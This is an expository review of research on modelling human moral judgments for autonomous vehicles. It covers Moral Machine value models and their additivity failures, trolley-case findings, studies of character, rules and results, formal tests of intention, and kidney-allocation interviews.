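The combined model's prediction was furthest from the data in a dilemma where the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. In the data, 99.4 percent of 649 visitors let the car kill the four people, while the model had predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, in which between 11.3 and 25.5 percent of visitors sacrificed the humans. The 99.4 percent is almost certainly an error of some kind, and a researcher who trusted it would have mistakenly added a rule favouring cats to the model.

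Their solution was to compare the simple model with the network instead of with the data. They call the method scientific regret minimization, because it counts only the errors that a better model could have avoided. The reasoning fits in one line:

average squared gap between model and data = average squared gap between model and true pattern + variance of the noise

Comparing the model with the network removes the noise term but introduces the network's own errors. This is an improvement once those errors are smaller than the noise, which requires a large dataset. The researchers could not observe the true pattern, so they took the network's better predictions as a sign that its errors were small enough.

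The combined model's largest disagreements with the network fell into clear groups. In one case from the 2019 paper, a man is crossing illegally in front of the car and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. Visitors saved the man 69 percent of the time. The network predicted 73 percent, but the combined model predicted only 31 percent because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a man and a cat. In another case, the car is heading for a man, a boy is in the other lane, and there is no signal. Visitors saved the boy 89 percent of the time, but the combined model predicted 58 percent.

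Agrawal and colleagues responded by adding contrasts between groups. A contrast is an extra term that applies when, for example, one side is human and the other animal, or one side is old and the other young. They added six, matching the six that the site's designers had built in without telling visitors.

A contrast can't be part of any character's value, because it depends on who is on the other side. The man gets a bonus when he faces a cat but not when he faces a woman. Raising the value of every human would reproduce the bonus for one human against one animal, but it would triple the bonus for three humans against three animals and change every choice between a larger and a smaller group of people.

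### A boy, an adult and a red light

The clearest failure of additivity in the data involves children who cross illegally. In one dilemma, visitors choose between a boy and an old man. Another adds the same adult character to each side. The table shows how often visitors saved the child's side when the car was heading towards it.

| Young side's crossing | Boy against old man | With an adult added to each side |
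|---|---|---|
| Legal | 88% | 88% |
| No signal | 83% | 80% |
| Illegal | 64% | 52% |

In an additive model, the two columns must be identical. Let c stand for all the context terms that apply. The difference between the sides is then

- without the adult: (boy + c) − old man
- with the adult: (boy + adult + c) − (old man + adult) = (boy + c) − old man

The adult's value cancels out, whatever it is. Under the logistic choice rule, a rate of 64 percent requires a difference of 0.58 between the sides, and a rate of 52 percent requires 0.08. But the difference must be the same in both choices, so no set of fixed values fits both rates. Any other rule that depends only on the difference between the two totals also fails, because it predicts the same rate for both choices.

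The two rates come from 11,578 and 5,745 choices, and the gap between them is about fifteen times its standard error, so it isn't noise. The gap is almost the same with a girl and an old woman (66 against 53 percent), and it remains when the car is heading for the old side instead.

When the young side is crossing legally, the extra adults don't lower the rate. They should lower it there too if their only effect were to make the two sides more alike and push people towards an even split.

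A better defence is to penalise each person who crosses illegally, as Kim and colleagues do when they count the pedestrians on red. The adult then adds a second penalty to the young side, and a penalty of 0.5 per person fits both rates on the bottom row. However, when the young side crosses legally on this site, the old side is always crossing illegally. The same penalty therefore predicts that adding the adults raises the young side's rate from 83 to 89 percent, but the observed rate is 88 percent either way. The penalty also puts the rate without a signal at 74 percent, which is too low.

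Agrawal and colleagues attribute the pattern to an age of responsibility. In their account, people who knowingly break the law give up some of their claim to protection, but a child may not know better. Visitors therefore excuse a child who crosses on red, unless an adult is there too. If they are right, the value visitors place on the boy depends on both the signal and who is with him. This explanation is plausible, though the choices alone can't show what visitors were thinking.

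The researchers then ran preregistered experiments, recording their predictions before collecting data. They recruited 2,086 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They tested the age effect with twelve comparisons, collecting 489 answers to each dilemma. They predicted a difference in the four comparisons where the young side crossed illegally and no difference in the other eight. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and seven of the other eight comparisons showed no significant difference.

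The paper's text describes the same effect as on the website, but the rates in its supplement show the opposite, with the young side doing better when the adult is present (71 against 64 percent in one comparison). The most likely explanation is that the column headings were swapped. Until someone checks the posted data, we can be more confident that there is a difference than about its direction. The direction doesn't matter for additivity, because the model allows no difference.

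### Criminals, and crossings without a signal

Adding a contrast between humans and animals improved the model but led to overestimates of how often people would save criminals. When the car was heading for a person, with no signal and a dog in the other lane, visitors to the site saved an adult man 79 percent of the time, a homeless person 75 percent and a criminal only 44 percent. Agrawal and colleagues had to add a separate contrast between criminals and animals, which removed most of the bonus criminals received for being human. They call this criminal dehumanization.

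In their experiment, participants again saved criminals less often than a man, an old man or a homeless person. All 18 comparisons were significant, but the effect was smaller than on the website. In the same situation as before, participants saved the man 85 percent of the time and the criminal 68 percent, so most still preferred the criminal to the dog.

A per-entity value model can account for this experiment, taken alone, by giving criminals a low value. The researchers reply that their model already gave criminals a low value and still needed the extra term. That argument depends on the website data and on the model they had built by then, so it is weaker evidence than the case of the boy and the old man.

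The third effect concerns pedestrians at a crossing with no signal, where nobody can tell who is in the wrong. If the car is heading for a woman and a man is in the other lane, visitors save her 51 percent of the time, about halfway between the rates for when she is crossing legally and illegally. If the car is heading for the man, they save him only 19 percent of the time, compared with a halfway point of 39 percent. The pattern was similar for athletes and large people. Agrawal and colleagues call this effect asymmetric responsibility and suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt only to the person they would rather save. Their experiment confirmed all eight predictions, four that there would be a difference and four that there would be none.

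Part of this asymmetry comes from measuring it in percentages. The logistic curve flattens near zero, so a penalty takes less from a low rate than an equal bonus adds to it. Suppose that crossing legally or illegally moves the difference between the sides by 1.1 in either direction, roughly the weight of the signal in the researchers' final model. If an additive model gives the man 19 percent without a signal, the halfway point between his legal and illegal rates is then 24 percent, even though the model treats legal and illegal crossing symmetrically. The observed halfway point was 39 percent, so most of the asymmetry remains after allowing for the curve.

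### How much the added terms recover

In the 2019 paper, the six contrasts raised the accuracy of the combined model from 76.3 to 77.1 percent. The network scored 77.4 percent, so six extra numbers closed about three quarters of the gap. On the larger selection of choices in the 2020 paper, they raised accuracy from 75.6 to 76.0 percent, which closed only a third of the gap.

Agrawal and colleagues needed three more rounds to close the rest of the gap between their model and the network. They added narrower contrasts, such as doctors versus other people and young people versus adults, and then terms for combinations of contrast, lane and signal. The final model matched the network at 76.8 percent. It has 21 contrasts, each with eight further terms for lane and signal, and 211 weights in all.

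Each of the model's 211 weights has a name, and the researchers call the model entirely interpretable. But the weights depend on each other, so an outsider would find them much harder to read and dispute than a table of values. In the final model a man's own value is 0.339 and a dog's is 0.333. Almost all of the preference for humans is now in the contrast, which adds 1.034. Overlapping terms account for the same choices, so a single weight means little by itself. Still, if a designer put only the 20 values from this model in a car, the car would hardly distinguish between a man and a dog.

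The researchers also tried to automate the search for missing terms. They started with every two-way and three-way combination of the original features, 1,562 terms in total, and repeatedly removed those that made no clear difference. The remaining 181 terms predicted 75.8 percent of choices, fewer than the six contrasts did. A contrast such as old against young depends on all the characters on both sides at once. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that it is at least a twenty-way combination, so a search limited to two-way and three-way combinations can't find it.

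A choice model can therefore include a lot of context, but only after researchers have identified what to include. In this case, that required fifteen million choices, a network to compare against, and researchers who could recognise what the model's errors had in common. The method also finds only patterns in the information the network receives. The Moral Machine's drawings give no information about speed, the chance of survival or whose fault the emergency was, so a model can match the network perfectly and still leave out all three.

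### A separate table for each person

Kim and colleagues analyzed the same data with a different model, which assumes that each person has their own set of values and that the values of people in one country cluster around a shared average. The model estimates the average, how much people vary around it, and which values go together. Someone who puts a high value on infants, for example, probably also puts a high value on pregnant women. Using these patterns, the model can estimate a person's whole set of values from a few answers.

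The model was tested on samples of between 4 and 128 people, drawn from 10,000 Moral Machine visitors who had completed a session. It learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the last five. It did better than versions that gave everybody the same values, and its accuracy rose as the sample grew. A version that modeled each person separately did not improve with a larger sample, because it did not use one person's answers to estimate another's values.

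Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American visitors took to answer. People were slower on dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50 percent. The researchers treat this as evidence for the model, and it does suggest that the model's predictions can separate hard dilemmas from easy ones. But it is weak evidence that people add up values, because any model that predicts choices well should show the same relationship.

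Giving each visitor a separate table of values for the boy, the adult and the old man allows for disagreement, but adding up those values still fails to predict the result. The adult still cancels out for each visitor, so each one saves the young side equally often with and without the adult, and so does the whole crowd. Without its penalty for each person on red, which has the problem described above, the model of Kim and colleagues can't produce the drop from 64 to 52 percent.

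Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared a value-of-life model with a deep neural network on simulated populations of Moral Machine players. The network did better when the simulated players departed from the value-of-life model's assumptions. Simulations can't show that real people depart from those assumptions, but data from the Moral Machine website show that they do.

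### Forced choices as a guide to policy

All of these models predict answers to a question with only two options. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray argued that this design makes people appear to prefer unequal treatment. When they made people in Britain and the United States choose, 87.7 percent would have the car save women over men. When others from the same samples could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 percent did so. Later surveys have also offered the equal-treatment option.

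Fitting the logistic choice rule to the forced answers gives a woman a value about 2.0 higher than a man's, which is a very large gap. Yet almost everyone in the same population would want the car to ignore gender. The fitted value measures how people break a tie when they have to, and a designer who takes values from such data could easily mistake it for a ranking that people endorse.

In a reply printed with the criticism, Awad and colleagues pointed out that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared from the data. They also objected to the survey's wording. Its two unequal options mentioned killing but the equal one didn't, although it could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study,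 support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions.

The reply also included new data from 585,531 users who, after their 13 dilemmas, had used sliders to state how much each factor should matter. The midpoint of a slider meant equal treatment. Preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and those crossing legally remained strong. The most common position for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint, even though the same users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas.

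Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own forced choices, so the sliders aren't an independent check. Even so, their results support Bigman and Gray on gender, fitness and status, and reasonably support the preferences for humans and for saving more lives. Age is still in dispute. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally, while slider users clearly favoured children, so the priority people give children seems to depend on how researchers ask.

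Awad and colleagues also acknowledged that their website's visitors chose to take part and don't represent their countries, and that every dilemma assumed complete certainty about who the characters were and who would die. They told policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. But in the same article, they hoped machines would "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community settles on. Three of them also co-wrote a proposal to automate such decisions by combining people's votes on Moral Machine dilemmas.

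In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objected to this use of the data. He argued that developers who score an algorithm by how often it matches the survey are measuring its agreement with the average respondent and presenting the result as a measure of ethics. He thinks this misunderstands the purpose of dilemmas. Philosophers change one detail of a case at a time until people's intuitions shift, which helps identify the detail that matters. A dilemma has no right answer by design, so it can't show whether an algorithm chose correctly.

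The claim about right answers is too strong for many of the site's scenarios, since few people would see a real dilemma in a choice between four people and four pets. LaCroix also grants that someone who denies that there are moral facts could treat public acceptance as the best available standard. His main point still holds, and it suggests a better use for the data. The comparison between the boy alone and the boy with an adult is the kind of variation he describes, and it shows something about responsibility that an overall accuracy score does not show.

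Researchers still use the Moral Machine site's material unchanged. In the laboratory study *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025), participants saw the original drawings and had to answer on gut instinct. Other researchers have put the dilemmas to language models.

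## Traffic stories that vary the driver's character, the rule and the result

People judge the two runaway-trolley dilemmas differently although the numbers of victims are the same, which counts against every per-entity value model. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley from five workers onto one. In the footbridge case, he can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. A model whose only input is who dies must give the same answer to both, whether it adds values, multiplies them or feeds them to a neural network.

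In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put both cases to 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine site. On average across the countries, 81 percent would sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51 percent in the footbridge case. Under the logistic choice rule, the switch result requires a difference of about 1.45 between the value of five lives and the value of one, while the footbridge result requires a difference of almost zero.

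The model can't account for these answers even if the man on the footbridge, who is large and isn't a worker, is given his own number. The visitors also answered a third case, the loop, in which the bystander diverts the trolley onto a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. The choice is again between one worker and five, and the bystander again only throws a switch, but the rate was 72 percent. In all 42 countries, the rate was highest for the switch case, lower for the loop and lowest for the footbridge.

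Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of these visitors were young, college-educated men. The 51 percent approval in the footbridge case is also high, since most people in older studies rejected the sacrifice. The percentages may therefore not hold for the general public. The differences between the cases are more reliable, because every visitor in the sample answered all three.

### The footbridge in virtual reality

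The footbridge rate also depends heavily on how researchers collect the judgments. In *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), the rate was 10 percent in text and 70 percent in virtual reality, with only 20 people in each group. In a second study, the rates were 10 and 63 percent.

Francis and colleagues suggest that the virtual scene made the deaths of the five so vivid that the harm of doing nothing outweighed people's aversion to pushing. That is plausible, but the scene also put pressure on participants. The five shouted for help, and a voice told participants that they could save the five by pushing the man, and that if they were going to do it, they should do it now.

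The size of the effect is uncertain. In most of the virtual footbridge experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi list, between 43 and 75 percent of participants pushed the man, and in one of them the share was only 12 percentage points higher than with text. People in virtual reality still respond differently to the switch and footbridge cases. In a small experiment with 33 people, everyone who had a switch sacrificed the one person, compared with 60 percent of those who had to push.

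### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The usual explanation is that the victim's role in the plan differs between the cases. In the switch case, his death is a side effect, because the plan would work even if he weren't there. In the loop and footbridge cases, the plan works only if his body stops the trolley, so the harm to him is a means of saving the others.

This changes the intention that people see in the act. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the everyday example of a man who raises his hand and hits a woman who has just stood up. We blame him more if he meant to hit her than if he only wanted to answer a question. Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that the distinction between means and side effects influences moral judgment through people's judgments of intention, while the distinction between acting and not acting does so mainly through their judgments of what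 caused the harm.

A context term that captures one of these distinctions therefore can't capture the other. The swerving penalty in the Moral Machine models captures the difference between acting and not acting. The bystander acts in both the switch and loop cases, so the penalty would be the same in each and couldn't explain why people judge them differently.

Without physical contact, it is less clear how much it matters whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Feltz and May (2017), in *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition*, combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They found a log odds ratio of 1.59, so if 80 percent of people accept a harm as a side effect, about 45 percent accept it as a means. They call this difference small, which seems to understate it. But it depended mainly on whether the agent harmed the victim through personal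 contact, and they report that some studies without such contact failed to replicate the effect.

*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) found an effect of personal force in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. The evidence on whether force matters more when the harm is intended was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern groups. In two virtual-reality experiments in Pucci and Gagliardi's review, however, participants sacrificed the man about as often by pushing as by making a gesture (53 and 55 percent in one, 64 percent for both in the other).

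Driving doesn't involve pushing anyone by hand, so the nine-point difference between the switch and loop cases is a better guide to it than the thirty-point difference between the switch and footbridge cases. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* describes a traffic version of the personal-force contrast. A driver swerves and either hits an old woman directly or hits a scaffold, which collapses and kills her. Based on earlier findings, the paper predicts that people will find swerving more acceptable in the scaffold version, although she dies in both.

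Harm as a means can also occur on a road. Suppose a truck's brakes fail as it approaches a crowd. It might swerve around the crowd and hit a small car that happens to be there, or it might steer into the car because the impact will slow the truck. The value table gives both manoeuvres the same score if the injuries are the same. The Moral Machine's choices between two groups of pedestrians involve only harm as a side effect, so even a very flexible model couldn't learn the distinction from them.

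### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

People who judge a driver also care about his character and whether he followed the rules. The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model divides a moral judgment into three parts: the person's character and intentions (agent), whether the action follows the rules (deed), and what happens as a result (consequence). Each part can be good or bad, and each good part should raise approval. The parts correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, respectively.

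Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, first tested the model on traffic. They wrote two stories with eight versions each, one for every combination of good or bad character, action and result. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is late driving a child to school. When the light turns yellow, the parent stops or speeds up to beat the red. The child then arrives on time, or the car has a minor accident and the child misses school. In the other story, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to an animal hospital and obeys or ignores a stop sign on the way.

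The same people are at risk in all eight versions of a story. A per-entity value model can score a collision differently from a safe arrival, but it must give the caring parent and the abusive one the same score.

In the study, 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10. Following the rules raised the rating by 2.73 points, good character by about 2.1 and a good result by 1.08. These effects were not additive, since a good result raised the rating by 2.1 points when the driver was a good person but only 0.8 when he was a bad one. So even a model that gave each of the three factors a fixed weight would not fit the ratings exactly.

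This evidence comes mostly from the school run story. The statistical model explained about half of the variation in ratings of that story but only 8 percent for the cat story, which the researchers advise treating with caution.

### Ethicists and students in 2026

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, repeated the test with slightly adapted stories and added video. For their first study, they recruited 457 professional ethicists through a bioethics journal. About half read the stories and half watched computer-generated clips of them. Each person rated one version of each story.

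With both groups combined, good character raised approval by 2.39 points (Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations, was 1.21). A good result raised it by 1.05 points (d = 0.53). The effect of following the rules was 0.14 points and not statistically significant.

In the second study, 146 students with no formal training in moral philosophy each watched 15 clips in a room with video projected all around them. The clips were drawn from five stories, and the new ones involved a cow on the road, an ambulance on a narrow mountain road, and a riot. This time the driver's character, the rule and the result all mattered, and character again mattered most. The table shows how many points each part added to approval when it was good instead of bad. The student figures are for what participants personally found acceptable.

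| Good instead of bad | Philosophers 2025, text | Ethicists 2026, text | Ethicists 2026, video | Students 2026, 360-degree video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | about +2.1 | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Rule-keeping | +2.73 | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| Result | +1.08 | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

The student estimates have their own weakness because Cecchini and colleagues left out the versions in which all three parts were good or all three were bad. Without those versions, separating the three effects depends largely on assuming that they simply add together, and the 2025 results suggest they don't. Character's estimated effect is so much larger than the others that this probably doesn't change the order.

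### Why the rule effect reversed

The ethicists' overall result for rule-keeping is an average of two opposite effects. Those who watched the clips approved more of drivers who kept the rules (+1.66), while those who read the stories approved more of drivers who broke them (−1.37). Cecchini and colleagues report a Bayesian comparison that favours no overall effect by more than 12 to 1, which is correct for the average even though both groups responded to the rules.

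The researchers say they have no compelling explanation. They suggest that a written violation may stand out less than a filmed one, that readers may have seen running a stop sign as a mere breach of convention, or that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused it. The first suggestion could explain a weak effect in text but not a negative one. The other two could explain why readers forgave the violation, but they don't easily explain why readers would prefer it.

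The text format can't be the whole cause either, since the philosophers in 2025 also read the stories and strongly favoured rule-keeping. The two text results are 4.1 points apart, about twelve times the standard error of the difference, so chance isn't a serious explanation. The samples and the wording differed somewhat. A mislabelled condition in the 2026 text group would also produce this pattern, which is a good reason to check the raw data.

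Whatever the cause, fitting a model to only one format is very risky. One driver might keep the rules but have a minor collision, while another of the same character breaks a rule and arrives safely. If the three effects are additive, the ethicists' text ratings put the rule-breaker ahead by 1.37 + 1.97 = 3.3 points, while the video ratings put the rule-keeper ahead by 1.66 − 0.13 = 1.5 points. A designer who used the text data would reward the vehicle for breaking traffic rules, and one who used the video data would barely penalize it for a minor collision. Pooling the data would be no better, because it would almost completely remove the rule term.

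In the Osnabrück experiments, the presentation format made little difference to which victim people spared. It evidently does affect judgments of character and rules, so a model's context terms may need more testing across formats than the values it assigns to lives.

Cecchini and colleagues found that the ethicists' preferences for virtue ethics, deontology or consequentialism made no significant difference to how they weighed the three parts, as with the philosophers in 2025. The researchers take this as support for building vehicles around shared moral judgments. But people who agree about a filmed yellow light may still disagree when lives are at stake, and the ethicists' shared judgment about rules depended on whether they read the story or watched it.

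### How far the stories apply to vehicles

All the drivers in these studies were human. The participants judged as onlookers, which is how most people will judge a driverless car, but their answers don't show what they would do as drivers or want as passengers. The collisions were also minor, and Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that a more serious crash might have affected participants' judgments more.

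The characters were also extreme. The clips began with scenes of cruelty to a child or a dog, and the researchers think these may have led viewers to overlook the collision. The 3.72-point effect of character is therefore the effect of learning that the driver is abusive, and it provides little evidence about the effect of milder differences between careful drivers.

Pflanzer and colleagues raise another difficulty: the stories told participants how the journey ended. A vehicle has to decide before anyone knows the outcome, so a fair judgment of its decision would consider the risk it took. Philosophers use the term moral luck for our tendency to blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one who took the same risk. A weight for "result" derived from these stories partly reflects that tendency, so a designer couldn't simply use it as a weight for expected harm.

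### Working out an intention from a causal model

Character may be hard to define for a machine, but psychologists have a precise account of intention. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, represent a decision as an influence diagram. The diagram has points for the choices open to a person, the events that may follow and the value of each outcome to that person, with arrows showing what depends on what. Their test for intention then has three steps:

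1. Find the plan with the highest expected value for the person.
2. Take the best outcome that the person can foresee from this plan.
3. Remove one part of that outcome from the diagram and find the best plan again. If the plan changes, the person intended that part. If it stays the same, the part was a side effect.

Suppose each life in the switch case is worth 1 and throwing the switch has a tiny negative value. Throwing it saves five people and kills one. If we remove the one person from the diagram, the best plan is still to throw the switch, so his death is a side effect. If we remove the five, there is no reason to throw it, so the agent intended to save them.

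In the loop case, removing the collision with the man changes the plan, because nothing would then stop the trolley from reaching the five. The agent therefore intends to hit him. But if he were hit and survived, the plan would still work, so the agent doesn't intend his death. The values of the six lives are the same in both cases, so the different results come from the arrows.

The test also covers plans with several steps. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a track with two switches. Throwing the first saves one person but sends the trolley towards five others, and throwing the second then diverts it onto an empty track. A table that scored only the first move would count five deaths. The influence diagram includes both moves, so it represents the first as part of a plan that kills nobody.

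To predict whether people find an action permissible, the researchers combine two scores:

permissibility = 0.8 × (score for intention) + 0.2 × (score for lives)

The intention score falls as it becomes more likely that the agent meant to harm someone. The score for lives depends only on the number saved minus the number killed, so it is a per-entity value model in which everyone has the same value. The lives score gets a fifth of the weight in the fitted formula.

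In a test of the model, 100 people judged a man called Hank after he had diverted a trolley. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. If diverting the trolley saved one stranger and killed two, participants tended to infer that Hank had wanted to kill the two, and few thought his action permissible. If the person he saved was his brother, they inferred that he put loved ones first, and they were more willing to accept the two deaths. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average answers.

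The fit is impressive, but all 11 arrangements used the simple side track, where the harm is never a means of stopping the trolley. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked the loop case only for the direction of the effect. With their published constants, an action that saves five and kills one scores about 87 percent if the harm is certainly unintended and about 16 percent if it is certainly intended. The rates on the Moral Machine site were 81 percent for the side track and 72 percent for the loop. Visitors to the site were answering a slightly different question, but that can hardly explain so large a gap in the loop case. As Awad and colleagues point out, people may be unsure whether the harm in the loop case is intended, but the formal test gives a definite answer.

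In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) developed a related definition that uses a different kind of causal model but gives the same answers in the standard examples. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), formal accounts of intent suitable for AI systems are surprisingly rare, partly because recent systems rely more on statistical inference than on logical reasoning. Both accounts also assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value.

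A value table could supply the numbers for the outcomes in such a diagram. To add intention to a per-entity value model, the designer would also need a list of the available actions, a model of what each would cause, and a way to find the best plan again after removing something. A penalty for using someone as a means is one more number, but determining when it applies takes more information than it does for a swerving penalty, which depends only on the vehicle's lane.

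### What a vehicle could intend

Cecchini and colleagues accept that vehicles aren't moral agents in the human sense, but argue that a vehicle has "functional analogs" of intention and character in its goals and its driving style, such as how it accelerates, brakes and behaves towards others. Developers could build in signs of good character, such as courtesy at intersections. Pflanzer and colleagues propose giving each of the three parts of the ADC model a weight and a setting between 0 and 1.

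The ADC studies give little support for treating driving style as character, because their drivers revealed their character through how they treated a child or a dog, though people may plausibly see a car that keeps cutting in as aggressive. Cecchini and colleagues say the finding needs confirming with participants in the driver's position before it becomes a design recommendation. If style did affect people as strongly as character affected the video group, that would also be a reason for caution, because a manufacturer could win approval with gentle braking and polite gaps without reducing the risk its vehicles pose to others.

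On another view, only the designers have intentions, and the vehicle carries them out. Sütfeld and colleagues come close to this when they write that a self-driving car's ethics "come pre-defined by the engineer", even if the only rule is to stay in the lane. This view works well for deliberate choices, such as a hidden preference for the vehicle's own passengers, but less well for behaviour that a system learned from data and that no engineer chose or noticed. In that case, the designers may have been careless, but they didn't intend the harm.

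Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' test can help even though it doesn't settle who has the intention. For the truck that hits a small car and so misses a crowd, an engineer could delete the car from the simulated scene, keep everything else fixed, and run the trajectory planner again. If the truck still takes the same path, the collision was a side effect. If it takes a different path, the plan relied on the car to stop or slow the truck. The result would show what part the collision played in the plan, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible for the collision.

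Onlookers may reason in a different order. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) describes a theory in which people start with the suffering and treat it as evidence that somebody intended it. They then ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, through an accident or a mechanical failure, and if so they regard it as a tragedy. The theory is about moral judgment in general and may not apply to vehicles. If it does, people could accept a death after a brake failure as a tragedy but blame someone for the same death if software had chosen between two victims.

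## Kidney allocation interviews and the case for richer learned models

A natural response to the evidence so far is to replace the table of values with a more flexible model trained on more judgments. The neural network fitted to the Moral Machine data shows that this can improve predictions, but only by about a point. How much more they can improve depends on how people make such choices, and records of their answers show only the result. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about which of two patients should get the only available kidney and asked them to explain their choices.

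### How people chose between two patients

The researchers interviewed members of the American public between January and July 2024. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, then made three choices, each between two patients. Each patient's profile gave six facts: the years of life the patient would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The last two choices were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose the same patient in one of these, and 12 did in the other.

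Participants disagreed about which facts mattered at all. Some favored patients with dependents because the transplant would help more people, while others thought this unfair to patients without children. Some held heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested he wouldn't look after the new kidney, and others did so because they thought he should answer for his past conduct. This second reason resembles the way Moral Machine visitors treated pedestrians who crossed on red.

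Half of the participants applied thresholds to the facts or transformed them in other ways. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them, comparing one child losing a parent with two, said "the suffering is enormous in both situations". After the interviewers mentioned that patients live five to ten years on dialysis on average, four participants gave weight to waiting time only in that range. Seven ignored differences they considered small, such as two years on the waiting list. Two of those seven also counted children only if the children or the patient were young.

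When the facts favored different patients, eight participants ended up deciding by a single fact and four gave each patient points. Many said assigning weights best described their method, but they couldn't say what the weights were.

Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said another fact about the patients might change their answer. Four changed their opinions during the interview. One ruled out working hours as a factor but then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life.

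Twenty people making three choices each can't show how common these habits are. People may also invent a rule when an interviewer asks for one. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't detect considerations that participants didn't mention.

### What each kind of model can represent

The usual linear model gives each fact a weight and adds up the results:

score of a patient = w₁ × years of life gained + w₂ × dependents + w₃ × years waiting + …

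It then applies the logistic choice rule to the two scores, much as Kim and colleagues' Moral Machine model does.

This suits the participants who gave points, but not the one who saw no difference between one child and two, because the model adds the same w₂ for the second child as for the first. A designer could replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no entry, but the model would then be wrong for participants who count them.

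A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, can easily represent thresholds but needs many branches to approximate a points system. Neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees) can in principle represent both.

| What participants did | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network or random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added up points | Yes | Roughly, with many branches | Yes, with enough data |
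| Used a threshold | Only if a designer adds it | Yes | Yes, with enough data |
| Let one fact change another's importance | Only if a designer adds it | Yes | Yes, with enough data |
| Ignored small differences | No | Yes, if it compares the patients | Yes, if it compares the patients |
| Wanted a fact that was missing | No | No | No |

Ignoring small differences causes more trouble than it seems to. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and take three invented patients:

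- A would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- B would gain 16 years and has one dependent.
- C would gain 12 years and has two dependents.

The rule prefers B to A and C to B because the years in each pair are close, so the choice depends on dependents. But it prefers A to C, because a gap of eight years is not close. No model that scores each patient separately can reproduce this cycle, however flexible its formula. A model that reproduces it has to evaluate both patients together, which means that patients no longer have fixed values.

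### Whether flexible models predict better

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model that captures such rules but is still readable. The model first edits each fact, for example by applying a threshold, and can let the edit depend on one other fact. It then adds up the edited facts and applies the logistic choice rule. This produces curves showing how much each fact contributes.

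The researchers fitted this model and several others separately to each person's kidney choices. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed known rules, including thresholds. The table gives the average share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | 15 people, four facts | 40 people, five facts | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
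| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Edited facts, then added | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The network and the random forest did no better than the linear model on the real choices. This doesn't show that people simply add up weights, because each person had given only a few hundred answers, and the Moral Machine network overtook simple models only at around 100,000 answers. Most of the comparisons also drew the patients' facts at random, so many were probably easy. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the models predict the hard ones, as it was in the Osnabrück experiment.

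The curves for one participant suggest that having one dependent instead of none mattered far more to this person than having two instead of one, and that years of life counted only for patients with no dependents. The linear model misses both patterns. The new model predicted 78 percent of this person's choices and the linear model 76 percent, a gap smaller than the variation between test runs. The curves are plausible given the interviews, but the accuracy figures alone give little reason to believe them. The new model also scores each patient separately, so it can't represent the cycle above.

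### From the hospital to the road

The kidney choice is useful for studying vehicles because it lacks many of the complications of traffic. There is no lane to stay in, nobody has to decide within seconds, and the profiles state the facts. If people still use thresholds and shifting priorities, time pressure can't be the only cause. Participants were also writing rules for future cases, as someone who programs a vehicle does.

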